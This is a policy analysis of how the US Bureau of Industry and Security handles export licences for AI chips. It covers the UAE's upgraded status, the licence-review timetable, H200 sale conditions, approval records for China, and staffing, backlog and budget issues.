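The United Arab Emirates moved to a less restrictive tier in 2026. It had signed a framework on AI cooperation with the United States in May 2025, and that November the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, with effect from 10 July 2026. The rule did not change Saudi Arabia's country groups.

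Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) gives the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) reasons for the upgrade, which include the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect sensitive American technology. BIS officials also cited an Emirati commitment to match its AI investments with spending on infrastructure in the United States. That commitment is weak evidence that chips will stay where the buyer puts them, though it may be a good reason for a trade agreement.

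Since the UAE joined A:5, only the Emirati government and companies that BIS has approved by name can receive AI chips and servers there without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the approved companies. Others can ask BIS to add them, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* criticises press reports that described the change as an end to licensing.

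A list of approved names reduces work much as validated status does. Officials examine G42 once instead of reviewing each of its orders. They still have to notice when an approved company changes owners or takes on new customers, without an incoming application to prompt them. The November control on data centres appears to apply to approved companies too, so G42 would need a licence to supply significant computing power to Chinese customers.

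Approval by name also invites suspicion of favouritism. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. The article does not establish that the investment influenced BIS, but a published standard for approval would make such decisions easier to defend.

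### Counting the applications

A hypothetical country shows how much work a change of tier can create. Suppose 200 unrelated companies there buy controlled AI servers each year, and each places two orders. Of these companies, 60 have American parents, 10 have Chinese parents and 130 have owners elsewhere. Of those 130, 100 buy no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, 20 buy more than that but no more than twice as much, and 10 buy more than twice as much. Assume that each order that needs a licence produces one application, and that companies do not change their behaviour in response to the rules.

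| Rule | Companies that must apply | Applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence only for Chinese-owned buyers | 10 | 20 |
| Licence for all except American-owned buyers | 140 | 280 |
| The same, with a low-volume exception of 26.9 million TPP | 40 | 80 |
| The same, with the limit doubled to 53.8 million TPP | 20 | 40 |

Moving the country into the group that now includes Malaysia adds 260 applications a year, and BIS also receives reports on 120 orders from American-owned buyers. Five such countries would add 1,300 applications, about 3.4 percent of BIS's total for fiscal year 2023. The workload would probably grow by more than 3.4 percent, because officials have to investigate a data centre's owners and customers, which takes longer than reviewing many other exports.

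The low-volume exception removes 200 of the 280 applications. Doubling the limit removes another 40, but lets through far more unreviewed chips for each application saved. If the 100 small buyers average 100 H100s a year each, the original exception lets through 10,000 unreviewed chips, or 50 for each application saved. If the 20 medium-sized buyers average 2,500 each, doubling the limit lets through 50,000 more, or 1,250 for each application saved. An agency short of staff would do well to have a low-volume exception and be cautious about raising its limit. In this country, it could probably set the limit well below 26.9 million TPP and still avoid most of the work.

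The example also casts doubt on BIS's estimate of 800 submissions for the Diffusion Rule. With the low-volume exception, this country produces 60 more applications than it did when only Chinese-owned buyers needed licences. Fourteen such countries would produce 840 more, before counting certificates or requests for validated status. The estimate could be right only if very few middle-group countries bought AI chips on this scale.

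The weakest assumption is that companies do not change their behaviour. A buyer that wants 10,000 H100s without a licence needs only six front companies under the original limit, or three under the doubled one. Some honest buyers would also rent from a nearby American-owned data centre rather than buy servers. This shift would reduce applications and appear in the exporters' reports instead.

### Country, headquarters or quantity

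| Basis for the tier | Work for officials | Fairness | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Little for each sale, but many harmless buyers have to apply | Treats a university like a front company | Ship through a neighbour in a better tier |
| Headquarters | Fewer applications, but each needs research into ownership | Treats neighbours differently because of their parent companies | Hide the owner behind a local company |
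| Quantity | Few applications, but someone has to keep a running total | Same limit for everyone, which favours small buyers | Split the order among several buyers |

A shipping address is the easiest of these facts to check, and customs officers can see it. Country is therefore the best basis for tiers when an office has few investigators, as long as the office can move countries between tiers quickly. Country tiers also burden ordinary buyers in restricted countries, so an exception for low-volume orders matters most in a country-based system.

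A headquarters test more directly targets the companies a government is worried about, but it works only if exporters can find the real owner, and some countries' company registers do not show who that is. The five-country requirement was added partly because the existing test for Chinese-owned buyers was not catching enough of them.

If the concern is that a buyer will train an advanced model, the quantity it buys tracks the risk most closely. Quantity is also the hardest criterion to administer, because an annual purchase limit works only if someone adds up sales by different exporters. BIS could reduce that work with an online system that keeps a running total for each buyer. Exporters would enter each sale before shipping, and the system would reject any that took the buyer over its limit. Officials would then need to review only rejected sales and groups of new buyers with the same address,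 directors or source of money.

Congress could also change these tiers. The Remote Access Security Act would put the data-centre control on firmer legal ground if it passed. Congress would help BIS most by leaving the numerical thresholds to regulation. The 1998 law wrote a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS into statute, and officials were soon required to visit business servers.

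## Reviewing a licence application

When the Texas company applies to send its 200 AI servers to Malaysia, American officials have 90 calendar days to decide the application or refer it to the president. *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), better known as Executive Order 12981, sets that limit. The order also lets the other reviewing departments, Defense, State and Energy, challenge a decision within fixed deadlines.

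### Ninety days

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* turns the order into a timetable. The table shows the latest day for each step if everyone uses all the time available.

| Latest day | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Registration | BIS |
| 9 | First review and referral | BIS |
| 19 | Requests for missing information | Defense, State, Energy |
| 39 | Recommendation to approve or deny | Defense, State, Energy |
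| 53 | Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee |
| 58 | First appeal | Any reviewing department |
| 69 | Decision by majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy |
| 74 | Second appeal | Head of a dissenting department |
| 85 | Decision by majority vote | Export Administration Review Board |
| 90 | Appeal to the president | Head of a dissenting department |

The company files online, but the review period starts only when BIS registers the application in its processing system. If a defect in the form prevents registration and BIS can't reach the company to correct it, BIS sends the form back.

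In the first nine days, a licensing officer confirms that the servers belong under 4A090 and asks for any missing documents. BIS can decide alone on types of application that the other departments have waived their right to review. It sends the rest to all of them at the same time. These waivers save a lot of work, because one letter from a department can cover a whole class of routine cases.

The Defense Department concentrates on national security and encryption, Energy on nuclear uses, and State on a wider range of issues that includes sanctions and human rights. Part 750 also lists four specialist groups that can advise the departments on missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing satellites, but it lists none for advanced computing.

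A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the law and the regulation that support it. If a department misses the thirty-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. One slow department therefore can't hold up an export, but a department with too few reviewers has no say in the cases it doesn't reach in time.

### When the clock stops

The 90-day count excludes much of the time an applicant spends waiting. If Defense asks on day 15 who will rent the servers, and the company needs three weeks to get an answer from Malaysia, the count is still at day 15 when the answer arrives. The count also stops while the company considers conditions that BIS has proposed.

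A pre-licence check on the buyer also pauses the review deadline. Officials must request the check within five days of deciding they need it and report their analysis within five days, but the visit has no time limit. If the operator or the Malaysian government prevents the visit, BIS considers that when deciding on the application.

BIS can also ask for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The State Department has ten days to send the request to that government, which has no deadline to reply. An application can therefore take most of a year without breaking the 90-day limit.

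### Who can overrule whom

If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy send representatives, and the company can present information in person. The chair, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, then decides alone, for which the regulation allows 14 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* says the chair decides within 14 days "on average", so some decisions presumably take longer.

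The chair can approve an export that Defense, State and Energy all oppose. Any of them can then appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are officials at about assistant-secretary level. Commerce chairs that committee but has only one vote. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal within five days, so a specialist who considers a licence dangerous has only that long to persuade a senior official to sign.

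A department that loses there can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, whose voting members are the secretaries of the four departments, and finally to the president. The 1995 order gave both bodies a fifth voting member, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which has since closed. That leaves four votes, so a tie is possible, and the order has no rule for breaking one. It also sets no deadline for the president.

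Congress may add another stage to licence review. Forkast reported in July 2026 that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included the AI OVERWATCH Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The measure would give Congress 30 days to block particular export licences by joint resolution. Legislators would then need to understand individual licence files, which they rarely see.

### Missing information and missing conditions

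Reviewers in the other departments don't always see the whole file either. GAO found in 2025 that BIS processed applications in CUESS, an unclassified system, and referred them through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few officials at Defense and Energy could open. BIS did not upload the reports to USXPORTS, so an Energy reviewer might not know that a report existed.

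Some reviewers recommended denial just to get more information, because recommending denial starts a dispute and BIS shares more documents before a dispute meeting. This creates extra work, since the reviewer has to make a legal case against an export that may be harmless, and the Operating Committee may need another two weeks to resolve the dispute even though there is no real disagreement.

BIS acknowledged to GAO that no single system held everything reviewers said they needed. BIS suggested letting CUESS pass documents to USXPORTS and building a portal for classified material, and it had asked Congress for $3.5 million to begin modernising its systems. It said that adding such functions to USXPORTS was Defense's responsibility. A cheaper first step would be to note in each referral whether a background report exists.

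Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. Nobody told Defense, whose officials discovered the removals later when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven and ultimately imposed them in the other two. In three cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they concerned items or uses outside the transaction. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent the departments in 2014 to discourage redundant conditions. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said both agencies' leaders agreed that it didn't allow BIS to remove conditions on its own.

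BIS's concern about clutter is reasonable, since an exporter who reads twenty conditions may overlook the two that matter. Its argument against restating an applicant's assurances as conditions is weaker. A condition makes clear to everyone involved what the licence requires, and it may be easier for investigators to enforce than a statement of what the exporter intends. Defense selected the seven cases, so they can't show how common the practice was.

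BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to discuss such conditions with the other departments instead of removing them. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because in these seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after the dispute process finished. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to consult the departments before changing conditions, to agree written guidance with them, and to give reviewers access to all relevant information.

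### The conditions on an H200 licence

Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China, an exporter must provide nine certifications to get case-by-case review. BIS promises in the rule to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but doesn't say what those methods are. The last column of this table therefore gives possible checks, which the rule doesn't prescribe.

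| Condition | Who does the work | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| The exporter states how many units it has shipped for use in the United States, and the chip's specifications | Exporter | Sales records, data sheets and laboratory results |
| Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users | Exporter | Delivery dates from American customers and production schedules from the foundry |
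| Exports to China and Macau stay within half of US shipments | Exporter | A running total across all licences, compared with customs filings |
| No military user, weapons programme or listed party gets the chips or remote access to them | Exporter, relying on the buyer | Name screening and intelligence |
| The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists expected remote users from China and seven other countries | Buyer, through the exporter | The buyer's billing and usage records |
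| A cloud operator will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Buyer | Interviews and contracts, with little outside evidence |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | Buyer describes it; exporter reports it | A visit, if the Chinese authorities allow one |
| A laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States | Independent American laboratory | Retesting a sample |

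The supply condition is hard to verify because a foundry's records show what it made, but not what it would have made for American customers without the exports. BIS could get useful evidence cheaply by inviting American buyers to report late deliveries, which they have a strong incentive to do.

Checking the volume limit is mostly arithmetic. All applications for a product draw on the same allowance, so an official has to add them up. An exporter that wanted to send 445,000 chips to one buyer would need to have shipped at least 890,000 in the United States, and at that minimum it could send none to anyone else in China. BIS's explanation of the rule measures volume by shipments of the product, but the regulation uses total TPP. The two measures give the same answer for identical chips but could differ if a manufacturer counted faster and slower versions together.

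Laboratory testing is the easiest condition to enforce, because the exporter must have the certificate before the goods leave. The laboratory needs to test only a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires laboratories to confirm only technical capabilities and functions, so a passing result doesn't show who will use the chips.

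Most of the evidence about users comes from the Chinese buyer. The exporter can collect a description of the buyer's screening procedure without knowing whether anyone follows it. A list of remote users is more useful, because officials can check the names against intelligence now and usage records later. The list covers remote users in eight countries, including China, so a large Chinese cloud company might have to name thousands of customers, and the list would soon be out of date.

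An exporter can also get case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before shipping. The four departments may therefore approve an application without having seen the certification. They would do better to ask for the sales figures and the user list with the application. Only the laboratory certificate has to wait, because the laboratory needs the finished chips.

The easier review policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where American inspectors would probably find it easier to get access.

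### What BIS approved

Outsiders can rarely examine licensing decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the Export Control Reform Act protects licence data from disclosure, but that the Bureau gives the data to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on request. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Act to publish some of the data.

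Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) puts the exact number approved at 879,868 chips, under 21 applications.

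EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for DiDi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure suggests that BIS limited how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, though the January rule doesn't mention a ceiling. J News Network reports that Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. If BIS did set a ceiling, publishing it would have saved Nvidia from preparing, and BIS from reviewing, an application that exceeded it.

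The records, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to American security rules and Beijing's distrust of the chips. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

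Sales probably grew after that. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in one quarter from the H200 and related chips in China, and that the company has since stopped shipping H200s there. The total of 879,868 is therefore a count of approved chips and a poor guide to how many arrived. Unused approvals can still matter, because BIS has said, according to VnExpress, that licences generally last four years and that exporters leave many partly unused.

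Observers disagree about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted by Inquisitr, said BIS seemed to have approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but a company that expects BIS to cut its request can ask for more than it needs. Nvidia described more than half a year of review, strict conditions and limited volumes. Half a year is about twice the legal limit, but negotiations over conditions could explain the difference.

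Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought BIS had approved the licences "with little scrutiny". The committee found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Officials can't use a rating that never varies to decide which buyers to investigate first.

Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". Inquisitr cites press reports that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company replied to a request for comment. Forkast reports that BIS had cleared Maginfra for H200s by July. If the offices were empty, a pre-licence visit would have been a cheap way to find out.

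Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received about 31 percent of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Selling to a listed company does not by itself break the January rule, which bars sales to "military end users" as the EAR define them and doesn't mention the Pentagon's list. But when one department lists a company as military and another approves a sale to it, someone should at least have to record the reason.

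The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kessler sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, adds that he insisted on personally examining nearly every licence application, a step that doesn't appear in Part 750. BIS says that several agencies take part in its decisions. A department that objected could have appealed to the Advisory Committee, where Kessler's agency could not have outvoted the other three.

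### Approve, deny, attach conditions or return

Approving an application takes the least effort at the time but can create the most work later. For about four years after approval, officials have to notice if the buyer changes owners or is added to a sanctions list, and they may need to check the goods after delivery. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a licence obtained with a false statement is void from the start, but neither measure recovers chips that have already been shipped.

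Denying a licence takes more work at the start than approving one. BIS must send the company a letter giving the legal basis for the denial, as much of its reasoning as security allows, any changes that would make it reconsider, and the name of an official to contact. The company has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS tells it otherwise. The company then has another 45 days to appeal. A denial leaves no goods to inspect, but the buyer may try again through another seller, so officials need to keep the reasons for the denial where the next reviewer will find them.

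The licensing office can return an incomplete application without action. This removes it from the queue, but a resubmitted application counts as new and restarts the 90-day deadline. An office that returns incomplete applications to meet its deadlines will receive many of them again, and its statistics won't show how long applicants have waited in total. Returning an application makes sense if the missing fact is essential and the company hasn't supplied it when asked, but a phone call is quicker for smaller gaps.

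Conditions let officials approve a sale they would otherwise refuse, but someone has to keep checking that each condition is met. If all 21 approved H200 and MI325X applications included the nine certifications, officials had 189 certifications to confirm. Before agreeing to a condition, reviewers could name the document that would prove compliance and the official who would read it. If they can't name both, they could drop the condition, or deny the licence if the sale would be unsafe without it.

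BIS could also approve large orders in instalments. It might release the first 10,000 of 75,000 chips, and the rest only after the buyer has supplied usage records or admitted an inspector. Officials would have more decisions to make, and a smuggler could comply until the last instalment arrived. But the seller and the buyer would both have a reason to produce the evidence, and if problems emerged after the first instalment, BIS could still withhold most of the chips.

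## Matching staff to the licensing workload

Releasing orders in instalments and confirming nine certifications per licence both take time that licensing officials may not have. Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes the rules and reviews applications, had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. The applications it processed each year rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to about 174.

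Congress roughly doubled BIS's annual funding over the same period, a 52 percent increase after inflation, and the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But only one of the 182 new positions went to Export Administration. Another 104 went to an office that looks for risky foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars, and 76 went to enforcement.

The unit's staff don't all work on licences, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists other duties, including reviews of foreign investment, treaty inspections and Section 232 investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and can lead to tariffs. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler (2026) counts more than a dozen Section 232 investigations since the administration took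 office. So the number of people free to review applications has probably fallen, even in years when the number of positions stayed the same.

### Estimating the backlog

BIS publishes how many applications it finishes and their average processing time, but not how many are pending. In a steady queue, the number pending equals the number finished per day multiplied by the average processing time in days. In fiscal 2023, BIS finished about 104 applications a day and took 38 days on average, which gives a rough estimate of 3,950 pending applications.

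| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Estimated cases pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days | 3,950 |
| Calendar 2024 | – | 60 days | – |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days | 5,180 |

The later figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. By this estimate, the queue grew by 31 percent between 2023 and 2025 while output fell by 20 percent.

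Actual waits could be much longer than the average processing time, which leaves out every application still pending. Suppose a hundred companies apply, and officials finish ninety applications in 30 days each and put the other ten aside. The average is 30 days, however long those ten companies have been waiting. If officials decide the ten after 400 days, the average rises to 67 days. An agency can therefore keep its average low by leaving its hardest cases undecided.

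Some reported figures suggest that matching staff to the licensing workload matters at the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, cites two people familiar with the data who said the number of licences processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025. Another person, who knows the bureau's operations, said applications fell by only 15 percent.

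If both are right, BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it also received about that many that year, it would have received about 34,600 in 2025 and finished 30,500, so the queue would have grown by about 4,100 during 2025. Applied to the same figures, the steady-queue formula instead gives a shrinking queue, from about 6,700 pending cases in 2024 to 5,180 in 2025.

The sources were anonymous and may have been counting different things, so the 4,100 figure is only an indication. BIS could settle the matter by publishing the number of applications it received. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for that number in a July 2026 letter, along with the legally required annual report for 2024 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

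### What exporters say

Exporters describe much longer waits than BIS does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed technology companies between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those that answered, 56 percent reported an average review time of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Only 22 percent reported an average within the legal limit of 90 days.

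The survey had 31 usable responses, nearly all from large companies and about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry. CSIS distributed it through three trade associations that want faster licensing. It warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The results also count each company equally, regardless of how many applications it filed.

A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, also had 31 respondents. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66 percent had licences pending for at least three months and 31 percent had licences pending for one to two years. These are shares of companies, not of applications, so a company with one application pending for three months and fifty quick approvals would count toward the 66 percent.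 Only about twenty companies answered some of the questions, and some companies may have taken part in both surveys.

The Semiconductor Industry Association collected data from dozens of members, including Intel and AMD, and found that licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average in fiscal 2023 was half that, at 38 days, but it covered all products and destinations. The person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average reflects unusually difficult cases.

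The surveys and the official average can still all be accurate. If one application in ten took 210 days and the rest averaged 46 days, the overall average would be 62 days. That would mean about 3,000 very slow cases a year, enough to account for the delays that a few dozen large chip companies describe. The surveys are therefore poor evidence about the typical application, but fairly good evidence that a group of technology exporters is waiting far longer than the law allows.

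### Why reviews slowed down

Most of the increase came before the events publicly blamed for it. The average rose by 22 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024, and by only two more in 2025. The staff departures, Kessler's personal review of licences and the long government shutdown all came after 2024, so they cannot have caused the 22-day rise.

Harder cases and a flat headcount are the most likely causes of the earlier rise. BIS had recently added controls on exports to Russia, and in October 2023 it extended the licence requirement for AI chips to dozens more countries. At the end of fiscal 2024, about 9 percent of its funded positions were vacant. BIS had hired temporary staff with emergency money that Congress provided after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but it later moved 30 of them into permanent Export Administration posts that were already funded and vacant. BIS's workload figures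 do not include the time each case takes, so outsiders cannot confirm that cases got harder.

A small shortage of staff can produce a large delay. If an office can finish 38,000 applications a year and receives 40,000, it ends the year with 2,000 unfinished cases, which is 19 days of work. Everyone who applies after that waits 19 days longer, even if the office keeps up with new applications from then on.

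It is unclear why the average didn't fall in 2025. With 15 percent fewer applications and the previous year's capacity, BIS should have been able to clear most of its queue.

Staff losses are part of the answer, though people often confuse figures for different groups. Bloomberg, citing the Office of Personnel Management, reported that BIS as a whole had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. Bloomberg's own review of staff profiles and interviews found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 people had left, but this figure doesn't show how many of them BIS had replaced. Warren's letter cites a loss of roughly 20 percent for the entire Commerce Department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the weather service, so it isn't evidence about BIS.

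At least 15 licensing officers left Export Administration, as did the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of its twelve most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025. A new officer can learn the regulations from a manual, but takes longer to learn which distributors have caused trouble before or which specifications a manufacturer tends to present too favourably.

The shutdown lasted 43 days, or 12 percent of the year. If all review stopped during that time and Export Administration was short of a tenth of its staff on average, its capacity would have fallen by about 21 percent. If it was short of a fifth, capacity would have fallen by about 29 percent. The reported drop of 25 percent in processed licences lies between the two. The calculation likely overstates the shutdown's effect, since BIS says only that it "slowed" reviews. Even so, staff shortages and the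 shutdown could account for most of the fall in output without any contribution from the bureau's leadership.

They do less to explain why some applications waited so much longer than others. Several respondents told CSIS that BIS appeared to be holding licences for China at the final stage until its leaders settled their policy. Companies that named China as a primary export market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. The second group had only seven companies, and China cases may be harder to decide. But more than half the companies in the US-China Business Council survey said comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration, which is evidence against difficulty being the main reason for the longer waits.

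Review by political leaders could also slow ordinary cases. Transport Topics reports that Kessler, who wants to see nearly every licence, now has software that lets him block any of them. BIS finished about 122 applications per working day in 2025, which would take ten hours a day to read at five minutes each. Unless staff choose which ones he sees, he must let most of them through almost unread or leave them waiting.

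Bloomberg also found evidence of a pause in licensing in early 2025, including photographs of a licensing officer's operating procedures. People familiar with a February 2026 staff meeting said Kessler denied there had been a pause, and some attendees groaned. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called accounts of that meeting false and said closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog.

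Which explanation is right matters for planning. More licensing officers would shorten a queue caused by lost staff, but they would not speed up an application that is complete and waiting for a decision about China policy.

### BIS's defence of its record

BIS says in its annual report that it processed licences "expeditiously". Processing took an average of 62 days, well within the 90-day limit and about the same as in 2024, despite the shutdown.

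The shutdown probably raised the average processing time in 2025. If review stopped for 43 days, about 5,200 applications already in the queue were delayed by the full 43 days, and another 3,600 that arrived during the shutdown were delayed by about half that on average. Spread over the year's 30,500 cases, these delays add about ten days to the average, assuming BIS finished all the delayed applications by December. Without the shutdown, the 2025 average might have been in the low fifties, a modest improvement on 2024.

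The comparison with the legal limit is weaker, because the limit applies to each application and an average can't show how many exceeded it. Where BIS gives the 62-day figure, it also doesn't say whether it excluded time when the clock was stopped, which exporters still spend waiting.

BIS accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" licence applications. It says that administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new licences for companies on the list, for unusual situations such as closing down a business in a sanctioned country.

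That is a real change of policy, but it explains little about the queue. The 2,100 licences over four years average about 525 a year, equal to 1.4 percent of the applications processed in fiscal 2023. Refusing nearly all of them needn't delay unrelated applications, such as one to ship valves to Japan. The number of refusals also doesn't show whether officials are now making better decisions about other applicants.

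BIS reports that it answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. Exporters complain that they can't reach the licensing officers who have their files. Both can be true, because a separate office handled the enquiries, and some callers may have been asking why they hadn't heard anything.

### Where the new money would go

For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $235 million to $450 million. Enforcement would get $179 million of the increase, or 83 percent, and grow from 299 positions to 669. Export Administration would get $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, and another $20 million for Section 232 work.

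Even those 38 people would mainly support investigators. Kessler told Congress that they would make the technical assessments and licensing determinations that enforcement cases depend on. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a law firm's summary of the request, adds that they would serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. More agents will open more cases, and each case may need an engineer to establish what the exporter shipped and whether it required a licence. This work could easily take up all of the new engineers' time.

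A good argument for putting enforcement first is that a licensing system smugglers ignore mostly burdens honest companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also argues that enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. BIS reported $324 million in penalties for 2025, more than its entire budget. But one settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, supplied $95 million of that year's $108 million in administrative penalties. Income that depends on one or two large cases is an unreliable way to fund salaries, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

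The House Appropriations Committee backed the full amount. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides $450 million, and members approved it by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November.

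The previous year's request shows how much funding can change between a committee's bill and the final law. BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and the House bill matched it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that the Senate committee proposed $211 million. BIS received $235 million, much closer to the Senate's figure.

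Even after Congress enacts a budget, BIS may not get to spend all of it. In March 2025 the White House budget office said it would block about $20 million of BIS's funding, more than a tenth of its budget, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year budget. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, describes a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December. Stopgaps normally hold agencies near their previous funding level, which makes it hard to recruit for new posts. Data-centre operators that already supply Chinese-owned customers above the November rule's limit must have a licence by mid-February. Even if Congress approves the full request before Christmas, officials will have to handle those applications with roughly their current staff.

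### Ways to add licensing capacity

Delegation costs almost nothing and could start within weeks. Kessler could list the cases he wants to see, such as AI chips for China and sales to companies on the Entity List, and let career officials decide the rest. CSIS recommends something similar for routine and low-risk applications. An official might approve a sale the leadership would have stopped, but Defense, State and Energy would still review most applications. Kessler could also check a random one in twenty of the delegated decisions, which at 2025 volumes is about six a day instead of 122.

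A written list would also help keep leaders from speeding up applications they favour. If they can step into any case, they can do this as easily as they can delay a doubtful application. The previous section described reports that Kessler sped up applications for Nvidia's H200 chips.

Publishing better figures is nearly as cheap. CSIS suggests a quarterly report or a live dashboard showing whether BIS meets the deadline for each stage, without confidential details. The most useful figures would be the number of applications received each month, the number pending and how long those have waited. If BIS published only an average processing time, officials could improve it by putting hard cases aside. BIS should also measure the time taken on a resubmitted application from its first filing.

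If BIS is holding China licences while it decides on a policy, it could say so. Companies would still wait, but they could plan around the delay and stop paying lawyers to find out about it. CSIS found that several companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to get updates on their applications, but small exporters usually can't afford to do that.

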